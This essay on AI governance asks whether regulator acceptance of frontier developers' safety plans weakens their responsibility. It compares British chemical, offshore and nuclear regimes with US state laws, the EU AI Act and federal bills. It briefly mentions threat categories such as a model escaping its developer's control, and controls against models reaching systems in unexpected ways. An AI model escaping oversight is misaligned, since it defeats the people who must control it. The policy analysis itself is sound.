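# Whether Regulator Approval of Safety Plans Weakens AI Developers' Own Responsibility

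## What a regulator can do with a safety plan

A safety plan is a document in which a company states the serious risks of its activity and how it will control them. Operators of chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear sites have written such plans for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started writing them more recently. Lawmakers now have to decide whether a public regulator should receive the developers' plans, examine them, accept them before the company may act, or also license the company itself. An old worry in safety regulation is dilution, meaning that once an official body has approved a company's plan, the company may put less effort of its own into safety or be held less responsible when something goes wrong.

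Suppose an official accepts a frontier developer's safety plan, and the developer then releases a new model that causes great harm. The developer can point to the acceptance. The official can reply that the developer wrote the plan, ran the tests and chose the release date. Who is responsible for the harm depends partly on the legal effect of the acceptance, which varies considerably between regimes, and partly on what "responsible" means.

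### From general duties to licences

Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, described a range of methods in British workplace safety law in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). At one extreme, the law forbids an activity unless the company meets a condition, such as holding a licence. Far more often, it only places duties on whoever runs the activity. Between the two, some regimes require the company to show that it has its major risks under control, with or without a formal verdict from the regulator. Cullen did not treat filing a plan as a separate step, but debates about AI law need to, because a statute can require a company to submit its plan without requiring anyone to judge it. Adding filing makes five steps.

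| Step | British example | Who decides, and when | What the regulator has stated | If the company departs from its plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty alone | Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | The company, beforehand; a court, if a prosecution follows | Nothing | A court asks whether the company kept risk low enough |
| Filing-only model | Notices of offshore well operations | The company, after a short waiting period | Nothing | The company must report material changes |
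| Examination | CIMAH rules for chemical plants, 1984 | The company; the regulator examines the report in its own time | The report contains enough information, or does not | Inspectors can compare the site with the report; the general duty still applies |
| Acceptance model | Offshore safety cases | The regulator, before operation | The company has shown on paper that it can control its major hazards | The departure is itself an offence |
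| Licence model | Nuclear sites | The regulator, before construction and again at later stages | The applicant is fit to hold the licence; later, a given stage may begin | Breach of a licence condition is an offence, and the regulator can withdraw the licence |

A general duty requires a company to keep risk low and lets it work out how. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which followed the Robens Report of 1972, requires employers to protect their workers, and others the business may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Cullen traced the phrase's modern meaning to a 1949 judgment. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only where the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this assessment before any accident happens. If a prosecution follows, the company must prove that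 it did everything reasonably practicable.

The courts have read the duty strictly. In the case against the trustees of the Science Museum, prosecutors had to show only that the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease might escape from a cooling tower. Other judges held that a company cannot avoid the duty by handing the work to a contractor, or by showing that its senior managers had no part in the breach. The 1974 Act also requires employers to write a safety policy, and a company official who fails to carry it out may face criminal responsibility even if no regulator has seen the policy. Since the regulator has not approved the policy, the company cannot cite its approval.

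The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm among five approaches that may be needed together.

Under the filing-only model, a company must write, publish or submit its plan, and may then act without an official decision on it. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* contain an example. A company that plans to drill an offshore well must normally notify the regulator at least 21 days beforehand, and must report any material change to the information in its notice. It may start once that period ends. The wait gives inspectors time to read the notice and use their other powers if it concerns them. If they do nothing, that does not mean they have endorsed the operation.

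A regulator can go a step further and examine the plan. The longest-running example is in the British chemical industry. An explosion at Flixborough in England and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in the 1970s led to the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, or CIMAH. Manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances had to send a safety report to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The HSE did not formally approve or accept the report but, according to Cullen, it could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it. The expert committee behind this design called it "supervised self-regulation" and preferred it to licensing, partly because it thought licensing tended to move responsibility away from the operator.

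The HSE took years to reach its conclusions. Existing plants had to report by July 1989, and the HSE had 331 reports by that August. In May 1991, a minister told the Commons that officials had examined 325 reports and found that 86 entirely met the requirements, according to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary proceedings. By the end of September 1992 the HSE had received 668 reports, of which it considered 207 sufficient and 109 insufficient, with 352 still under assessment (Hansard, 1993). Plants could operate before the HSE reached a verdict, so its slowness did not hold up the industry. But this meant that hundreds of plants had reports the HSE had not finished assessing, and some had reports it thought inadequate.

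These exchanges also show how easily examination can look like approval. In the 1993 question, the member of Parliament asked how many reports the HSE had "accepted as complying". The minister replied only about whether reports gave "sufficient and suitable information", which is a narrower claim. Companies whose reports passed got a "confirmatory letter", and a company might well have read it as accepting that its report complied.

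The successor rules, known as COMAH, changed the regulator's role again. Britton, an HSE official, explained in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*, written shortly before the rules took effect in 1999, that an existing site's continued operation would not depend on acceptance of its report, and that the operator would keep the duty to design, build and manage the site safely. But the regulator would have to prohibit operation if it found a serious deficiency. Under the draft rules, the operator of a brand new site also could not start construction, or later start operating, until the regulator had given its conclusions, so new sites would need something close to acceptance. An assessor would read each report at least once, but the team would examine only selected parts in detail. It would rarely visit sites to check the information unless assessors suspected a serious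 deficiency.

Under the acceptance model, a company needs the regulator's approval before it can act. The Health and Safety Executive's *Permissioning and licensing* page uses the word "permissioning" for every regime in which work can start or continue only with the regulator's consent, its licence or its acceptance of a safety case. The standard example is offshore oil and gas, where operators have had to submit a safety case and wait for the HSE to accept it since the Piper Alpha inquiry. The safety case must show, among other things, that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has an adequate management system. By accepting it, the HSE endorses that demonstration. The operator then commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures it described, which Cullen summed up as "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

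Under licensing, the law forbids an activity to anyone without a permit, and the regulator can attach conditions to the permit or withdraw it. Cullen found few British examples, among them nuclear installations and asbestos work. The justification is that the hazard, or the perceived hazard, is so great that weaker controls would not be enough.

A nuclear licence at first depends more on the applicant than on any detailed plan. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the regulator may grant one when the applicant has a suitable site and an organisation able to manage nuclear safety. It does not need the full pre-construction safety report yet. Detailed control comes afterwards, through some 36 standard conditions, most of which set a goal and leave the licensee to choose the method. The regulator also sets hold points, which the licensee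 may not pass without permission. These typically include the first structural concrete, the arrival of nuclear fuel and a reactor's first sustained chain reaction. For each, the licensee submits a safety case for that step. The regulator can also approve a particular arrangement so that the company cannot change it without asking again. Under the *Nuclear site licences* part of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a breach of a condition is an offence by both the licensee and the person with duties on the site who committed it.

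Cullen noted that a licensing body must invest heavily in expertise, and called withdrawal of the licence a strong sanction but "a somewhat blunt instrument". After the rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea in the 1960s, the inquiry reported in 1967 that the authorities could have enforced safety procedures on it only by revoking the licence, since the law provided no criminal penalties. The regime had a gatekeeper, a public body whose consent a company needs before it starts, but that body could do very little about an operator who ran the rig badly after getting consent.

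### Three meanings of responsibility

In everyday speech, the company that "is responsible" may be the one that manages the risk from day to day, the one that must explain a failure, or the one that is punished or pays compensation. British safety law starts with managing the risk. The Health and Safety Executive defines the duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, and holds it legally responsible for managing and controlling that risk. The company that ran the plant usually also has to explain a failure and pay for it, because it has the records and the money. But this is not always so, and a regulator's approval can affect each kind of responsibility differently.

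Nuclear licensing shows that a strong gatekeeper can leave two of them largely in place. One licence condition requires operations that may affect safety to be controlled by suitably qualified people whom the licensee has appointed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says the purpose is to keep responsibility for day-to-day activities, and control over them, with the licensee. The UK government likewise states in its national report on nuclear safety that licensees have primary responsibility for safety under UK law. As for payment, the 1965 Act makes operators strictly liable (without proof of fault) for injury and damage from a nuclear occurrence, within legal limits, and requires them to hold insurance or other funds to meet claims. Proof that the regulator had agreed to every step would not by itself defeat a claim.

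It is harder to make one party alone responsible for explaining a failure. After an accident at a licensed site, the public will want to know why the operator failed and why the regulator gave permission. The CIMAH figures suggest that this happens even without formal approval. The companies had written the safety reports and ran the plants, yet a minister had to account to Parliament for how many reports were adequate, and the HSE's policy was not to name the companies whose reports fell short.

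A company's safety management can weaken even if its liability stays the same. It may know that it will pay in full for an accident and still let its engineers treat the accepted plan as complete, so that they stop looking for hazards the plan missed. Liability rules do not directly prevent this, although the prospect of paying gives managers a reason to. The reverse can also happen if a statute contains a compliance defence, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it met the regulator's requirements. Staff might run the risk controls exactly as before, while victims bore some or all of the cost of a failure.

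When a regulator accepts a frontier developer's safety plan, the law could treat separately the questions of who controls the model, who must explain decisions about it, and who pays for harm. The developer still controls the model because it can restrict or withdraw it, unless it has released the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), after which nobody can reliably recall it. The official who accepted the plan now has that decision to explain as well. Who pays depends on the wording of the statute and on the courts, and the word "accepted" does not settle it.

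### What a frontier developer would submit

The scope of an official's acceptance also depends on the document. A frontier developer's safety plan is usually a safety framework, a company-wide policy for severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. The developer names a few dangers, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It sets capability thresholds for each, describes the tests that will show whether a model has reached them, and promises safeguards if it has. The promises differ between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta promised not to release a model in its "high" risk tier, while Amazon would deploy a model above its threshold once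 it had put appropriate mitigations in place. Unlike plans in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically had no explicit numerical limits on risk, and there were no standardised external audits to check whether companies followed their frameworks.

A safety case is narrower and has to prove more. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An offshore operator writes one for a specific platform, with its own layout, wells and hazards. An AI developer would write one for a specific model and form of release, and would have to argue from test results that the remaining risk is acceptable. The two documents can fit together, because frameworks commonly call for either a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk after the developer has applied its safeguards.

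Proposals for AI approval differ on which document the regulator would judge and when. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval for training a model, releasing its weights and opening access to it through the company's own servers, and assumes that developers would have to make a safety case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual scheme for the decision to start training. Companies would first notify the government of large planned training runs. As the risks grew, they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually the regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance.

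If the official in the opening case accepted a framework, they endorsed a set of thresholds and promises, perhaps months before anyone had tested the model. The developer could have kept every promise and still released a model that did harm in a way the framework didn't cover. If the official instead accepted a safety case for that model, the regulator agreed that it was safe enough to release, and would have much more to explain when the model did harm.

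## How AI laws and bills treat developers' safety plans

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lawmakers have so far chosen much lighter rules. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws that rely on documents the developer writes, and none requires official approval before release. A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026 includes such approval, and some critics say the White House has practised it since June 2026 without a statute.

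### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, test for them, choose safeguards, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must review the framework every year and publicly explain any material change. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments.

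The public can therefore read most of what the company has written. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. No state body rules on whether the framework is good enough, and SB 53 gives none the power to block a model's release. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

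This makes SB 53 more than a publication rule. A developer that departs from its plan faces a penalty, as a British offshore operator does, but no regulator judges the plan beforehand. Because the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. A filing law can therefore reward modest plans even without regulator approval.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause, which the final law left out, would have worked like the general duty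 in British law.

The definition of harm also limits what a framework has to cover. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, compared the California and New York laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths, injuries or damage, a condition the federal draft did not include. A developer could therefore leave a series of smaller harms out of the framework required by state law, even if their total was just as large.

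Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Like the other two laws, it relies on transparency, frameworks and incident reports, but it adds a yearly independent audit, an outside check that voluntary frameworks have lacked. The auditor is not a public official, so a company still cannot claim that the state has accepted its plan, although it may well cite a clean audit if something goes wrong.

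In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### What the EU AI Office may decide

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries this risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whatever the provider has written or filed, so in this respect EU law is closer to a general duty than the state laws are.

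The details of the safety framework are in a separate, voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code writes a framework and gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, access to it within five business days of confirming it. The company also sends the office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria in its framework, and commits not to proceed if it is not.

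The AI Office does not have to accept the framework before the model goes on sale. It can judge afterwards whether a signatory is keeping to the Code, and whether a company that did not sign has found another adequate way to comply. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. If these reveal a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can call on the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers start in August 2026.

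This resembles the British CIMAH regime for chemical plants, but the EU has a clearer power to act on what it finds. The EU's one formal endorsement came in August 2025, when the Commission concluded that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. A signatory can therefore say that officials approved the template it used, though they have not approved the thresholds and safeguards it chose to put in it.

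### Voluntary review in Washington

The US has no federal statute that requires frontier developers to submit safety plans. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, developers may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

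Officials finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. The order allowed the government to classify the tests used to designate models and left the designation to the director of the National Security Agency, as Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sources told Axios for a later article, *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state of the art".

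The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this arrangement is voluntary in name only. It based this mainly on two episodes. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

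The GPT-5.6 episode looks like approval before release. OpenAI showed officials the model and its plans, held back the general launch for 12 days at their request, and went ahead after they agreed. The Anthropic episode was different because Anthropic's models were already available and the government used a compulsory power to restrict them. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

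The argument that these episodes amount to a licensing system depends on the link between them. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not say so, and a company might agree to a short delay because it wants good relations with the government or shares the government's concern. Both episodes happened before officials finished the framework in August, so they cannot show how it works. Nevertheless, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

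The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim. The developer of at least one leading closed model waited for the government's agreement and had good reason to think that refusing could hurt it. There is no sign that officials accepted a safety plan the way the British offshore regulator does. They agreed to a launch without publishing their reasons.

That could make responsibility harder to settle than under a formal acceptance regime. If a cleared model caused serious harm, the developer could say that the government had seen it and agreed to its release. The government could reply that the programme was voluntary and that the order ruled out any preclearance requirement. No published decision would show what officials had examined.

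In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, adopted a charter in October and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

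The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

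Under the accord, the company hires the auditor and sets the standards, and its own board checks the result. The commitments are voluntary and have a public timetable, but Stan noted that the auditors have no binding deadline. This form of self-regulation keeps ownership of the safety work inside the company, as the Robens tradition recommends, but lacks the enforceable general duty on which that tradition relies.

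### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills on frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models, what standard the models must meet and what happens if the government does nothing.

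Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the three that requires approval before a model's release. The government would rely on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime. However, each model would need its own approval, and in that respect the scheme is more like the acceptance of an offshore safety case than a nuclear site licence.

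The FRONTIER Act would leave more to developers. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed the original version in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), described an under secretary of commerce who would receive incident reports, set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the organisations that verify them. The licence requirement would apply to the verifiers, not the developers.

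*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, describes duties that grew with a company's size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers above that threshold that also had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years had to register, publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The analysis calls it essentially a visibility bill, backed by an emergency power. The revised version keeps a power to block but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

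Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The discussion draft that followed goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

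The SAFE draft also covers model development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, although only MONITOR requires approval. They say the SAFE draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency power to halt models would start almost immediately.

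Other proposals have stalled or remain drafts. Opponents have blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. A fixed period of access gives a reviewer time to test a model, but it becomes a consent requirement only if the developer must wait for the reviewer's answer.

A group of senators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar worked on a bill that would both require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have. Everett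 and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks were at a standstill by late September.

Of the American proposals, this draft is closest to the British approach of a general duty backed by a regulator. The developer would have to work out how to prevent the harm, and the official would step in only when a particular model looked unsafe.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would allow the government to intervene in far fewer cases. According to The News International, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could examine the company, which could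 pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department.

Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for a suspension. The draft bars every other department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. This appears to respond to the events of June, but Commerce itself imposed the export controls then. The bill would prevent a repeat only if Commerce, too, had to go through the court. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, calls the bill's policies sensible, and the bill's thresholds are high.

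### Britain's missing power to halt a model

Britain has no frontier AI statute, but its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November 2026 that this cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The ten gaps the committee listed in the British framework include the lack of independent checks on safety claims, evidence before release, a legal right to examine models, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

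The committee also held that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, by contrast, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the government set them, a company could no longer defend a release just by showing that it had followed its own plan, though it might claim that it had met the official threshold.

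Most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China. A British regulator could restrict a model's availability in Britain, but could not easily control how a foreign company trained it or used it internally.

### A power to block and a need for consent

The table places each regime on the scale from a general duty to a licence. It counts a rule as requiring consent only if the developer must wait for an official decision.

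| Regime | What the developer provides | Must an official agree before release? | Who can block | Nearest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Public framework and model reports; incident reports to the state | No | No state body under the Act | Filing-only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No | No state body under the Act | Filing-only |
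| Illinois, 2026 Act (enacted) | Framework and incident reports; yearly independent audit | No | The Act relies on disclosure and audit | Filing-only, with audit |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, for signatories | No | The Commission, after finding a breach or serious risk | Examination, with direct duties |
| US voluntary review (since June 2026) | Early access to covered models | Not in law; in practice for GPT-5.6 | Commerce has used export controls | No formal step; some consent in practice |
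| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal standards, an auditor and a board review | No | Nobody under the accord | Self-regulation |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Models for independent verification | Yes | The new regulator | Acceptance or licence |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Evidence for independent verifiers | No | The government, for dangerous models | Examination, with a power to block |
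| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Framework; access for government evaluators | No general approval step | The commerce secretary | Examination, with a power to block |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (stalled) | Undecided; testing was in dispute | No | The government, subject to court challenge | General duty, with a power to block |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Access for registered evaluators | No | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Court order for imminent threats |

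Most of the proposals let the government block a model but do not require developers to get consent before releasing it. The difference matters when officials do nothing. With a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the government notices the danger, gathers evidence and perhaps persuades a judge. If consent is required, the developer must wait until it has persuaded the regulator, so a slow or understaffed office can hold up a safe model as easily as a dangerous one.

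Responsibility also falls differently when an official has consented to a specific model, because the developer can cite that decision. An official who failed to use a power to block has to explain an omission, and can often say that the developer had not revealed the problem. The Robens tradition's warning about approval therefore applies most directly to MONITOR and to informal clearances such as the one for GPT-5.6.

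If the government tests every model before release, the testing can be mistaken for approval. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Even so, a developer might well present an evaluated model as cleared, much as British chemical companies could read a confirmatory letter as acceptance.

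The SAFE draft could give the same impression more strongly. If government evaluators had worked inside the company, tested the model and raised no objection, the public would probably assume they had agreed to its release. The draft would need to state what the lack of an objection means, or a court might have to decide after an accident.

To block the release of an open-weight model, a government needs advance notice, enough time to test the model, and legal authority to act before the weights are public. A short waiting period, like the 21 days for offshore wells, can make this possible without requiring approval for every release. But the federal review that came closest to requiring approval in 2026 excluded open models.

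## The view that official acceptance weakens responsibility

Some people object to making a company wait for an official's consent, as the MONITOR Act would, because they believe a company looks after its own risks better when no official has told it that its plan is good enough. This objection is much older than AI. In Britain, people who hold it often trace the idea to Lord Robens's committee on workplace safety, which reported in 1972.

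### What Robens blamed for accidents

Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed the committee in May 1970. Robens was a former Labour minister who had chaired the nationalised coal industry. His appointment was controversial because a tribunal had strongly criticised him and the National Coal Board over the 1966 Aberfan disaster, when a colliery tip slid onto a Welsh village and killed 144 people.

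At the time, about 1,000 people a year died at work in Britain and half a million suffered injuries. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that the committee found nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. A new regulation for factories, shops or offices took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. The rules dealt mostly with physical conditions, such as machine guards and ventilation. Only one in six of the accidents that factories reported had involved breaking a particular rule.

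The committee called apathy "the most important single reason for accidents at work" and thought the law encouraged it. In its view, generations of detailed rules and visiting inspectors had led people to see safety as a job for outsiders, so more rules and inspectors would not help. It wrote that the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It expected directors to act first, since junior managers and workers were unlikely to care about safety if the board did not.

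Robens had been blunter in a book published in June 1970, as the committee was starting work. He complained that the law made managers resentful and kept their attention on its "minimum requirements". Critics today make a similar complaint, that regulation encourages companies to do only enough to pass.

The committee had much stronger evidence that the law was a mess than that it made people careless. Reported factory accidents rose from 1959 and reached 268,648 in 1964, but Sirrs's *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* reports that inspectors thought better reporting, higher output and a harsh winter explained much of the increase. Under the old system, the fatality rate for factory workers fell from 17.5 per 10,000 in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, according to Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy*.

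The one-in-six figure is also ambiguous. By the late 1960s, inspectors believed that guards and other engineering measures had already prevented most of the accidents such measures could prevent. If so, most of the remaining accidents fell outside the rules partly because the rules had worked.

### From detailed rules to official approval

The Robens committee criticized detailed rules written by outsiders. Its complaints about obsolete regulations don't apply directly to safety plans, because the company writes the plan and the regulator only judges it. Others later extended the committee's reasoning to approval: if employers leave safety to whoever writes the rules, they may also leave it to whoever approves the plan.

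The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards made a version of this argument in 1979. The Health and Safety Executive had set up this expert committee after the Flixborough explosion of 1974 to advise on plants where one failure could devastate the surrounding area. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to Williams (1992). The committee proposed that operators identify such hazards and notify the authorities, that they prevent or control accidents, and that there be measures to limit the damage from any that still happened.

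In its second report the group considered strongly interventionist licensing and decided against it. According to Cullen, it thought such schemes discouraged innovation and tended to "transfer responsibility away from the operator". Cullen presents this as an expert judgement about a tendency and gives no example of an operator that relaxed because it held a licence. The group objected only to heavy-handed licensing. Its preferred design, which became the CIMAH regime, still had the regulator examine each company's report, but without formally approving it.

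After the Piper Alpha disaster, Cullen recommended that offshore operators wait for formal acceptance of their safety cases, even though he warned that overly detailed rules could "detract from the responsibility" of the duty holder.

### How approval could weaken effort

Dilution could happen in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

The simplest version of this view is that the company stops looking for hazards once its plan is accepted, because the engineers who wrote the plan move on to other work. If this is common, companies will rarely revise accepted plans unless the law makes them, and inspectors or accidents will reveal the hazards that the plans missed. Some testimony supports this. In June 2026 the Hazards Forum, a British network for industries with major hazards, brought together about 30 senior practitioners from those industries and their regulators. According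 to *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, the Forum's summary of the discussion, companies are reluctant to revise their safety documents because revision reopens settled questions. A company that finds a new hazard after acceptance may therefore create trouble for itself by writing it down.

A company may also write its plan for the assessor instead of for its own staff. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. The environmental impact assessment for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station, has 44,000 pages. If companies write for the assessor, we would expect the documents to keep growing while the people running the plant know little about what is in them. Some of this is a formatting problem that companies can fix without a change in the law. For example, Sellafield, another nuclear site, presents its evidence at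 three levels of depth for three audiences.

A company that writes its safety plan to satisfy an assessor may falsify results as well as pad the document. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that recommends an approval system for frontier AI models, concedes that a company might report test data fraudulently because its model is unsafe, because it wants overwhelming evidence to speed up approval, or because some results are embarrassing. A company that only has to file its results may also want to hide bad ones from the public and competitors, but a company has much more to gain from hiding them when the results decide whether it can sell its product.

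The company may also aim for whatever the regulator will permit. The British standard is to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Participants in the Hazards Forum discussion said that ALARP increasingly means as low as the regulator will permit, so that the regulator, rather than the company, drives risk reduction.

This need not lead to less effort. Participants thought over-compliance might be the rational response, because different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, regulators sometimes tell operators that only a court can settle a question, and the operator alone bears the consequences of getting it wrong. A company in this position might work hard on safety but let inspectors' likely requests set its priorities, spending heavily on those and neglecting a hazard that no inspector had raised.

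These are the impressions of a small group, and the members who have to produce 800-page documents have an interest in shorter ones. But the group included regulators, and nobody in it argued for less regulation. The bigger problem is that the industries it discussed combine general duties, acceptance and licensing. An inspector can enforce a general duty so closely that companies defer to the inspector's view, even if no official accepts a plan. The drift in the meaning of ALARP is therefore evidence that companies defer to regulators, but not that formal acceptance causes them to.

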